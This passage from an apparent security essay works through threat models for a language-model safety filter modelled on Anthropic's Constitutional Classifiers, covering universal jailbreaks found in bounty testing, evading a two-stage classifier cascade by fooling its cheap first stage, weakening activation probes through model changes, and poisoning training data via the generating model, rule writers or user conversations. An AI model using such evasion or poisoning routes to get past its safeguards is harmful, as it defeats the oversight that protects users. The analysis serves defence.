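This vendor could reasonably keep funding its response to evasion first, then add two-person approval and narrower agent permissions. After that, it could add independent retraining and test how many planted files it takes to create a backdoor. The result would show whether the vendor should spend more on filtering the public feed.

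### A filter around a language model

The same procedure gives a different answer for a filter that stops a language model from responding to dangerous requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several accounts of one such system. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human testing for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model past its safeguards that work across many requests. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computation.

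According to Anthropic, the next version still raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. If the second figure means percentage points, that is 3,800 extra refusals per million harmless requests, almost four times the 0.1% false-positive limit for antivirus products. A wrongly refused question usually does less harm than a deleted driver, because the user can rephrase it or go elsewhere. Even so, *Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, says the added computing and refusals limited how practical the system was to use.

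Outsiders can attack this kind of filter by sending it requests. Anthropic offered rewards for breaking its system, and participants found one universal jailbreak. Its researchers later identified two classes of attack that could evade the earlier filters. This is good evidence that evasion remains possible, though it doesn't show how often real users manage it. As with any cloud model, the developer can at least watch for repeated attempts.

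The newer system changes who and what the threat model must cover. It judges each response together with the conversation that led to it, in two stages. The first classifier uses little compute and checks every exchange, then sends suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. An attacker who fools the first classifier never faces the second. If the first stage catches 99% of dangerous exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 94%. The system also uses small classifiers called probes, which read the language model's internal activity. Anyone who can change the language model might weaken the probes without editing them, so the developer should retest them whenever it updates the model.

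How an attacker could poison a classifier depends on where its training data comes from. Suppose a developer writes rules about what to block, has a language model generate all the examples, and pays contractors to check some of them. Outsiders can't submit training data, but a few people and one model influence almost everything the classifier learns.

| Source of risk | Antivirus vendor | Filter with in-house data | Basis for the filter entry |
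|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who test inputs | High | High | Evidence from Anthropic's tests |
| Outsiders who supply training examples | The main route for poisoning | Low, unless the developer trains on users' messages | Judgement |
| The model that generates examples | None | High, because one flaw could affect thousands of examples | Judgement, supported by experiments with poisoned language models |
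| Contractors who check examples | Low, if analysts do this work | Medium | Judgement |
| Staff who write the rules | Medium, through labelling rules | High, because one changed sentence could affect a whole topic | Judgement |
| Staff who set the threshold | Medium | Medium | Judgement |

The rules are probably the easiest of these to protect, because a second person can read a short document and question a change. The generating model is harder to protect, because inspecting its output may not reveal a hidden problem, as the Phantom Transfer attack showed. The developer could generate some examples with an unrelated model, train a second filter on them and examine the requests on which the two filters disagree.

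Outsiders may also have an indirect route. If the generating model was trained on public web pages, someone could have planted backdoor documents there, like those Souly and colleagues tested. Nobody has shown such a backdoor passing from web pages through a generating model into a working filter, so counting this as a threat is a matter of judgement.

The public route to poisoning the filter would become much more direct if the developer started retraining it on users' conversations or on jailbreaks that outside testers submitted. An attacker could then send messages designed to enter the training data, much as spammers sent false reports to Gmail. Before making that change, the developer should revise the threat model and estimate how many examples any one group of accounts could add.
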